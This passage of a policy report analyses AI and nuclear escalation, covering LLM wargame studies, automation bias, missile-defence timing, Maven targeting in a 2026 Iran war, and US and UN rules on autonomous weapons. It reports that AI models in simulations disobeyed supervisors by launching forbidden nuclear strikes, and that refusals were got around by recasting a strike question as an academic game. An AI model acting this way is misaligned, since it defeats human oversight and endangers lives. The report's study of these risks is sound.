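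In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. Gemini recommended a nuclear strike most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Claude never recommended a nuclear strike. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, nuclear threats and strikes made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of a model's answers.

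The team then measured how much this combined share depended on details of the question.

| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| The model advises North Korea instead of the United States | The average share rises from about 10% to 31% |
| Added sentences say that the state's survival is in danger and mention a strategic nuclear strike | DeepSeek rises by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2 by 4.2 and GLM by 4.1, with no significant change for the other five |
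| The same, but with a tactical strike | DeepSeek rises by 5.4 points, with no significant change for the others |
| No change except the order of the options | In 24% of cases, a model's five answers include both nuclear and non-nuclear actions |

Some of the differences between countries may be reasonable. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

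The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that people can foresee what their limits permit. If a model chooses a nuclear option one time in five in a given scenario, an officer who runs that scenario five times has about a 33% chance of seeing no nuclear choice, and might conclude that the list is safe. All five answers matched in only 43% of the escalation cases. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended strikes most often.

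A model's willingness to use nuclear weapons can depend on language and on how the question is framed. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a contest over an imaginary resource called "oranium", in which only one side had nuclear weapons and using them won the game outright. Some models launched far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when Touchent presented the question as a move in an academic game. Such refusals are therefore a weak safeguard, because rephrasing the question can get around them.

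Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers can show only so much, since the models could not negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information. When the team added "none of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

### Do simple constraints reduce escalation?

The most direct experiment on the claim is in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), by Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. They repeated the calm-world version of the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, then added constraints that an ordinary user could set.

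Elbaum and Panter varied the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its output is. At a low temperature, the model mostly chooses its most probable words. They also tested three short additions to the model's instructions. The first was a summary, about 50 words long, of research on escalation. The second told the model to write privately about how to balance its objectives against the risk of a bad reaction, and the third told it to write about ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

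| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Less than one point lower | −8% |
| Write about balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Write about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The lowest temperature setting and the de-escalation instruction each cut violent actions by more than 80%, and with the instruction, nuclear actions fell to zero. This supports the claim that acting within human-set parameters prevents escalation, because someone with no technical training could add the instruction in a minute.

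The drop to zero may be due to chance. Under the original settings, each nation took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or about six in total across eight nations and ten runs. If those six came from six different runs, another ten runs without any would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But the nations respond to each other, so all six could have come from a single run. If one run in ten includes nuclear actions, another ten runs would avoid them about 35% of the time without any new instruction.

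Elbaum and Panter tested only Mistral-7B, a small model that they chose because its developer had done little to make it safe. They reasoned that constraints that worked on this model should also work on better ones. That is plausible, but a larger model might also be more likely to ignore 50 words of advice if it pursued a goal more effectively. The study did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so it is unclear how much the restraint hindered them.

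Lowering a model's temperature should make violent choices less frequent when they are already improbable, as they mostly were in Rivera and colleagues' simulations. If a strike were the most probable choice, a lower temperature would make the model choose it more often.

The most important limitation is that all eight nations received the same constraint. A real rival might have none, and GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game in which it showed restraint and its opponent did not. Escalation also slowed but did not stop. The average score on the last day was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction, compared with 11.1 without it.

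Elbaum and Panter's results show that careful instructions can substantially reduce escalation when everyone uses them. The results don't justify their broader conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Elbaum and Panter left all 27 actions on the list, so they tested advice about how to choose, not a ban on any action. Removing the nuclear attack from the list would have ruled out nuclear use at any temperature setting.

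### When a model disobeys

The difference between advice and a ban matters because language models do not always follow instructions. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting on their own in simulations could violate instructions and a superior's commands, and that stronger reasoning often made catastrophic behaviour more likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the study covered 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and that models sometimes disobeyed by launching nuclear strikes a supervisor had forbidden.

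This result does not challenge the claim about obedient machines, but it weakens the assumption that the machine does only what people authorised. In Payne's games, a model could not take an action that was missing from the list, because the program would not have carried it out. An order in ordinary language does not guarantee that a model will keep to authorised actions if it can still operate the weapon.

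### Where the escalation comes from

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubt that these studies have found an aggressive tendency in the models. Their 2026 paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes three versions of a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute.

In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave that side an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

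League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training texts that contain much more about threats and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot tell the two explanations apart. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and that change could explain the result.

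The other studies suggest that objectives and dispositions both matter. GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE when asked identical questions, which a difference in objectives cannot explain. But GPT-5.2, which was tested in both 2026 studies, recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, yet reached that level in every Payne game with a deadline. Those games averaged 11 turns, and a 2% chance of a strike on each turn would produce one in only about 20% of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games, including the scoring, the deadlines, the accidents and the counting of threats as nuclear use.

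If escalation depends mainly on the objectives a system is given, that lends some support to the claim that human-set parameters prevent it, because people write the objectives and can write more cautious ones. But most governments in a crisis want to settle the dispute on favourable terms. An officer could easily give a system that goal without realising that, combined with the list of permitted actions, it made a nuclear strike much more likely.

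League and Dawson also found signs that models sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. Such a model might repeat the restraint shown in past nuclear crises or act on the aggressive theories that strategists wrote about them, and no one could tell which from a list of permitted actions.

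They propose a fairly cheap experiment to distinguish between the explanations. It would run one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether the players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a list. Varying the length of the list and restricting only one side would be just as useful for testing the claim about parameters.

All of these results apply to particular model versions. Rivera and colleagues tested the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the 2026 studies used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Gemini 3 and 3.1. Newer models are now in use and may behave differently. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" and expects the models to be used more and more as advisers. Even if models are used as advisers, an armed force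 that had tested its software and approved a list of options would need to repeat the tests after every update, because the updated model could make different choices from the same list.

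## How speed and trust in machines weaken human control

If AI only advises, a person makes the final decision, and the written order can require this. But that person can lose control even if the order stays the same. They may have less time for each decision or come to trust the software's output too readily. The threshold for using force may also shift from an attack that someone has observed to one that the software predicts.

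### Three minutes or 36 seconds

Suppose an officer must approve every target that an AI system recommends. With 200 recommendations in a ten-hour shift, the officer has three minutes for each, perhaps enough to open a recent satellite image and check a list of protected sites. If an upgrade raises the number to 1,000, the officer must still approve every target but has only 36 seconds for each, even without breaks.

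When an officer has to review more recommendations in a day, missed errors can grow faster than the workload. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong, and the officer catches 80% of the errors when spending three minutes on each recommendation but only 30% when spending 36 seconds. At the slower pace, the officer reviews 200 recommendations a day and misses two of the ten errors. At the faster pace, the officer reviews 1,000 and misses 35 of 50. These catch rates are invented, but any loss of attention would also make missed errors grow faster than the workload.

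Spending less time on obvious targets helps the officer catch errors only if the wrong recommendations look doubtful. If 900 of the 1,000 cases are obvious and take ten seconds each, the officer has four and a half minutes for each of the others. But a building that an old record wrongly lists as a barracks may also look obvious and get only ten seconds.

A better solution is to limit the queue to 200 recommendations per reviewer and add staff if the software produces more. This human-set parameter directly protects the time for review. It suits a planned bombing campaign, where the attacker can slow down, but not missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace.

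The advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. Five seconds would let an alert operator stop an obvious mistake, but it would also let one person approve 7,200 targets in a ten-hour shift. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado by mistake in 2003 had longer to decide, about a minute.

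### Hitting a rocket while its engines burn

The time available is shortest in *boost-phase* missile defence, which tries to hit a rocket while its engines are still burning. The National Academies' *U.S. Boost-Phase Defense* explains that the rocket is an attractive target at this stage because it is bright and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But the engines of an intercontinental missile burn for only a few minutes.

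The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines the timing of defending against two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. A defender first has to detect the launch, then track the rocket long enough to calculate where to aim.

| Seconds after launch, unless stated | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 | 30 |
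| Computers know where to aim | 65 | 45 |
| Engines stop | 289 | About 170 |
| **Burn time left after detection and tracking** | **224 seconds** | **About 125 seconds** |
| Latest useful hit, leaving Alaska and some northern cities undefended | 285 | 165 |
| Latest useful hit, defending Alaska too | 260 | 145 |

The officer does not have those 224 or 125 seconds to think, because the interceptor needs most of them to reach the rocket. To defend Alaska against the Hwasong-18, it has to reach the rocket in 100 seconds. The American Physical Society concludes that the interceptors must fire "almost automatically, i.e., with no decision time".

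A defender can gain time by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer to the launch site. The study estimates how many the United States would need against ten missiles launched in quick succession, if it did not try to defend Alaska or the northernmost cities.

| Time allowed for a decision | Ten Hwasong-15s | Ten Hwasong-18s |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 4,000 interceptors | About 16,000 |
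| 30 seconds | About 5,500 | About 36,000 |

Giving a person half a minute to think therefore requires another 20,000 interceptors against the solid-fuelled missiles. The number rises steeply because the area an interceptor can cover is proportional to the square of its reach. If launching later shortens its reach by a third, it covers less than half the area.

Even against the slower missile, the extra 1,500 interceptors needed for a 30-second wait would cost roughly $30 billion to $50 billion at the study's older prices for hardware and launches. Cheap commercial rockets might cut that cost by a factor of ten or more. The same wait would shorten the reach of interceptors on ships or drones by about 135 kilometres against the Hwasong-18, leaving nowhere safe to station them against a launch from north-central North Korea.

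These estimates bear on Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered on 27 January 2025. According to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), the order calls for an architecture that includes, "at minimum", large numbers of space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase. The physicists modelled a North Korean attack and did not assess a Golden Dome design, but in any boost-phase system, detection, tracking and interceptor flight use up part of the same short burn.

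Opponents can shorten the burn further, and Defense One (2026) expects Russia, China and North Korea to respond to such a system with faster-burning rockets. It says that stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack would take hundreds of thousands of satellites even if the rockets burned for three minutes. Better sensors and machine learning might speed up tracking, but the American Physical Society says nobody has yet measured how much time they would save. The burn times are also estimates, and an earlier model gave the Hwasong-15 ten seconds more, according to a technical supplement from the American Physical Society (2025).

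Whoever writes a boost-phase system's firing rule and decides when to switch it on therefore controls it. Their decisions matter more because a launch could harm other countries. Interceptors aimed at North Korean missiles would usually reach them over China, and a damaged missile's live warhead could fall on China, Russia or Canada. If the software mistook a satellite launch for an attack, as Russian operators misread a research rocket in 1995, it would destroy another country's property before anyone could check the launch notices.

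A defence that waits until the missile's engines have stopped gives a person more time to decide. Warheads from North Korea coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and Defense One estimates that space-based interceptors would have perhaps 15 minutes to reach them. The disadvantage is that decoys can coast alongside the warheads. Designers choose when the system will intercept years before any alarm, and that choice affects how much control people will have.

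### How people respond to a machine's advice

More time helps only if people use it to question the machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some received a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

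People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also affected their answers.

This suggests that a short introductory course might make an officer more likely to accept a wrong answer. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training. Its participants were also members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake, so it is better evidence of the pattern of trust than of how often a naval crew would defer to a machine.

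*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), found stronger deference. Participants in a simulation had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty, then heard a robot agree or disagree. The robot disagreed at random, so its objections contained no information. People still reversed their identifications and decisions to kill in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

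Trusting AI too little is also a problem, as it was among the least experienced people in Horowitz and Kahn's study. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that the national-security experts they surveyed were less willing to act on intelligence that AI had analysed.

It is hard to say how much an officer should trust a machine, because deferring to a good one is often sensible. Suppose software identifies approaching craft correctly 95% of the time, an officer working alone does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and the machine will be right in about 83% of those. An officer who always defers to the machine will therefore make fewer mistakes than one who never does, but will catch none of the machine's errors.

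What matters for escalation is how often the vessel fires on harmless craft, and how often it fails to fire on real attackers.

| Who decides to fire | Harmless craft fired on | Real attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5% | 5% |
| Machine and officer must agree, each judging separately | 1% | 24% |
| The same, but the officer drops half of all disagreements with the machine | 3% | About 15% |

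In both the second and third rows, the vessel is ordered to fire only if the officer approves, but the officer's deference to the machine triples the number of harmless craft the vessel attacks. The remedy is for officers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's output, as Horowitz and Kahn's participants did. That takes time, so a shorter decision period also makes it harder to guard against automation bias.

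Commanders may also resist the safer rule because, as the table shows, it misses almost a quarter of real attackers. In peacetime most approaching craft are harmless, so the rule prevents many mistaken attacks for each real attacker it misses. In a battle, the missed attackers could easily outnumber the mistaken attacks prevented.

### When a prediction counts as an attack

The patrol vessel is ordered to fire only on craft that attack it. Its software can start classifying a craft's behavior as an attack earlier in an encounter, even if the order doesn't change.

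| What the software treats as an attack | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A missile is flying towards the vessel | A sensor error |
| A boat's targeting radar has locked on to the vessel | Routine tracking, or a threat meant only to intimidate |
| Several boats have moved into positions from which they could attack | An exercise |
| A model forecasts an attack within the hour | Anything that resembles attacks in the training data |

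Faster weapons put pressure on a navy to move down the table. A missile fired from 15 kilometres away at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. If the vessel needs 20 seconds to shoot it down, an officer has 30 seconds to decide. Against a missile twice as fast, the officer has five seconds. But if boats usually lock on with their radar 30 seconds before they fire, the navy can treat the lock as an attack, which gives the officer 35 seconds.

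The officer again has about half a minute, but now has weaker evidence. A rule that guarantees time for human review can therefore encourage a navy to act earlier, on signs that are easier to misread. Acting before the launch also makes the boat and its crew the likely target, because there is no missile yet to shoot down. Shooting down a missile harms nobody if the attack was a false alarm.

Forecasts also face the same base-rate problem as nuclear early warning, but the problem is worse for forecasts because an intention leaves less evidence than a missile. For example, if 1 in 1,000 approaching boats intends to attack, and a model detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of harmless boats, only about 4% of its alarms will be correct.

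Acting on a forecast also destroys the best evidence of whether it was right. If the vessel waits and no attack comes, its owners learn that the model was wrong. If it sinks the boat first, the log may record a successful defence, and engineers may train the model's next version on that log.

A well-chosen parameter can prevent much of this. The navy could allow the system to wake the officer, move the vessel away or ready the interceptors in response to a forecast, but to fire only at a missile in flight. The Strategic Air Command's standing instruction in June 1980 similarly let the duty officer start the bombers' engines on an unverified warning but not send them to attack. The navy would also have to keep the definition of an attack fixed and treat any software update that changed it as a new order.

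### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The largest recent test of human review under time pressure is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines intelligence and recommends targets. The war is evidence about how much control reviewers keep when software produces targets quickly, but not about whether a machine could start a war, because people chose this one.

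In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, stated the official position that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, and wrote that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. In September a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

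The journalist O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Reviewers may have had longer than 86 seconds for each target, since many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war.

The capacity of targeting software has grown much faster than any staff could. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The Army told Congress's audit office that it had identified 55 targets a day with AI in one deployment and might reach 5,000 with better tools, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire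 Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. Twenty people reviewing targets for ten hours a day could spend more than three and a half hours of work on each of 55 targets, but less than two and a half minutes on each of 5,000.

The worst known failure came on the first day, when missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. The sources on the strike vary widely in reliability.

**Official findings.** A United Nations fact-finding mission said an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which falls short of a court's verdict. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the same conclusion about a strike on a sports facility. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper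 said in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the school strike with an American missile. The Pentagon had not published that inquiry by late October, so there was no official American account of AI's role.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on unnamed people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still listed the Minab school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Maven recommended the site for attack. They also said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

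**Opinion.** Petraeus, who was not presenting an official finding, said he believed that a person made the final decision.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the strike on the school in Minab involved both reduced time for review and misplaced trust in an outdated record. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and the record would have made the school look like an ordinary military target. A person in the loop could have prevented the strike only by checking a newer source. But people also bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated records before Maven existed, so the case does not show that AI makes such errors more common.

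There is little evidence on that broader question. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm increased when American forces introduced early AI targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This weakens the assumption that better data processing automatically makes strikes more careful, though the timing alone does not prove that the software caused the increase.

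Witnesses warned members of Congress on 16 September that human approval may not ensure control as AI reduces the time available to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including researchers and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody speaking for the Pentagon. Their testimony is informed opinion and includes no measurements of how long any reviewer spent on a target.

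One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. If so, the war is an example of the problem most relevant to this report, in which a system stays within its limits while its supervisors lose control.

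Defenders of the current process say it still has enough checks. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review targets and Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority. These checks answer the fear that Maven chooses and attacks targets by itself, but not the concern about time, because a lawyer's check still formally counts as a review when it lasts 36 seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that meaningful control also takes training, certification and regular exercises, and that a state unwilling to pay for them "has already delegated the decision to the machine".

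### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Petraeus praised in October is still mostly a plan. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets deadlines of 7 January for a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability.

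A new command of this kind needs legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command.

The command could strengthen or weaken human control. The mission statement emphasises building unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. That favours large numbers of unmanned systems. If one operator supervises 50 drones instead of five, each drone gets a tenth of the attention, even if the rules for using force do not change.

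But the memo also tells the services to create career fields for robotics. Specialists who spend years with these systems might learn when to distrust them, which Patriot's crews in 2003 had little chance to do. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate draft would make the Pentagon study how AI affects essential fighting skills. An operator who no longer practises identifying aircraft unaided will find it harder to notice when the software misidentifies one.

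### The case for speed

Slowing every system down would also cause deaths. The frigate Stark's automatic gun was on standby when Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors, and in 2003 Patriot units that had to wait for approval could not have stopped many ballistic missiles. ARI wants a minimum decision time but accepts that a drone with no authority of its own becomes useless when jamming cuts its link. An enemy that knows a defence must wait for a person can also attack in numbers no person could handle.

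Fast interception may even make nuclear escalation less likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence gives leaders time and options in a crisis. A president who expects a missile to destroy a city within minutes may feel forced to retaliate before it lands. If an automatic interceptor destroys the missile first, the president can spend hours finding out who launched it and whether they meant to before deciding whether to retaliate.

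If interceptors stop each missile 90% of the time, a president facing a single missile, perhaps one launched by accident, has a good reason to wait. But the same defence would stop all of ten missiles only about 35% of the time, and the American Physical Society stresses that one nuclear warhead on a city would be a catastrophe. It also says that no system so far has proved effective against realistic intercontinental attacks. A rival may respond to the interceptors by building more missiles, which would leave a future president facing the larger attack.

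Faster target selection can leave people more time to review the targets. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people can. If software prepares a list in ten minutes instead of five hours and the strike still takes place that evening, the reviewers gain almost five hours to check it, unless the commander uses that time to order more lists.

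## What current rules and agreements would prevent

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, a commander could spend those saved hours on more target lists, because the policy sets no minimum time for reviewing a target. The directive took its current form on 25 January 2023. It is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. It still applied in the summer of 2026, when a Senate committee proposed turning parts of it into law.

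### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also defines an operator as a person (Sari, 2026). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The patrol vessel in the disputed strait is autonomous under the directive because the officer describes a kind of behaviour and the software decides which craft are showing it.

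The boundary can be unclear. An officer who tells a weapon to attack "the boats in this bay" has arguably selected a specific group, which could move the weapon into the category with lighter rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap and calls for an update.

Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association says the phrase has never been clearly defined. American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that it means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. By that standard, an officer who sets good parameters and then loses contact with the vessel may have exercised enough judgment. The standard therefore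 comes close to making the third step of the claim official policy.

The directive addresses the missing premise of foresight mainly by requiring tests. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and the armed forces must test it again after changes to its software. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use in the field. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent, which is most likely in a crisis.

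Weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed ships and bases are exempt from the senior review if operators supervise them. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels against objects but not people. The exemption makes sense for interceptors that can hit only incoming missiles. It is harder to justify for a weapon that fires at the source of an attack, though a navy could call that weapon defensive too.

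The directive also misses part of the problem because it aims to prevent *unintended engagements*, in which force hits people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. In Deeks's underwater encounter, State B's vehicles did what their owners had told them to, so a reviewer looking for unintended engagements could read their rules and find nothing wrong.

### The Senate's draft law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons, and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would also give "appropriate levels of human judgment" some practical content. Systems would need:

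- supervision by human operators, who receive enough data to monitor them
- a way for people to intervene or end the operation
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The first three would help most when events unfold slowly and the radio works. The committee did not set the minimum decision time that ARI wanted.

The records could be more useful than they seem. If an update made a vessel start treating a radar lock as an attack, its targeting log would show the change even though the order to the vessel looked the same as before.

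The committee also wants a central store of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose one in 1,000 encounters with foreign craft ends in an unwanted attack, and one in 100 comes close. After 200 encounters, the Pentagon would have an 18% chance of having seen at least one such attack and an 87% chance of having seen at least one near miss. Engineers could then fix a bad rule before it led to an attack. How much this helps depends on what crews report. If two fleets jam each other's sonar for an hour, each obeying its rules, and then separate, the crews may not consider it a near miss.

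Testing would remain the main safeguard, and the bill assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check it. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The text is much firmer on nuclear weapons. It would ban using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which would rule out the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019. It would not stop AI from analysing the warning a president acts on, and the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Brzezinski almost recommended retaliation after a false alarm even though no machine had any power to launch, and the same could happen under this law.

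None of this was law by early December. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate text was still the committee's. On 3 December, Congress was still considering what the bill should say about AI chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

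### Limits on targets, duration, area and scale

The most detailed list of parameters comes from UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that conducted the talks, asks states to:

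- limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements a system can undertake by itself
- keep the system within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects
- ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself

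The draft would also prohibit using a system if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, a weapon counts as autonomous if it identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention in those tasks. The experts added that this is true even when a person has set the target's parameters.

The cap on engagements is probably the most useful of these against escalation because, like a limit on total shots, it ends one side's part in an exchange once reached. The experts gave no numbers, though, so a state could allow its vessel two hundred engagements and still say that it had set a limit.

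The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to go further and ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable to understand, as well as those that target people. It would allow the rest only where no civilians are present, with effective human supervision and limits on their targets, duration, area and scale. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to restrict them to *military objectives by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These remain military objectives over time, whereas a civilian bus that is a lawful target while carrying soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a weapon finds it. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it had been removed by the summer of 2026.

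This rule is a sensible way to protect civilians in a war, but it could make escalation more likely in a disputed strait in peacetime. A vessel that followed it would leave tankers and ferries alone and engage only warships, and sinking a foreign warship is one of the most likely ways to start a war. The rule also depends on correct identification. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner they believed was a fighter, which would have been a military objective by nature.

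The rule would help more if it covered only incoming missiles. Of the four examples, only the missile has no crew on board and can be destroyed in flight without damaging another country's territory, so this limit would nearly match the condition under which the claim holds. Neither the Red Cross nor the UN experts proposed it, because they were trying to solve a different problem.

### How the Geneva talks ended

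The experts adopted their final report on the night of 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 member states of the convention had agreed on the basic elements. The report affirms that states need human judgment and control to comply with the law, and describes measures for achieving this.

The final text leaves out a good deal that earlier drafts contained. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that the chair told delegates on 3 September he had removed a paragraph, which Austria said covered manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States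 and others for further cuts. The final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it refers only to the law of war, not to international law as a whole.

Both changes matter for escalation. A predictability requirement would have pushed states to supply the foresight that the claim assumes. The narrower legal scope leaves out the United Nations Charter's rules on when states may use force. The law of war requires that the patrol vessel's target be military and that the harm to civilians not be excessive, but a shot could meet both requirements and still start a war.

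Some governments read the wording on control as requiring less than others do. Turkey stated for the record at the United Nations that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia told a preparatory meeting that existing law already applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Austria replied that a patchwork of national interpretations would undermine the law.

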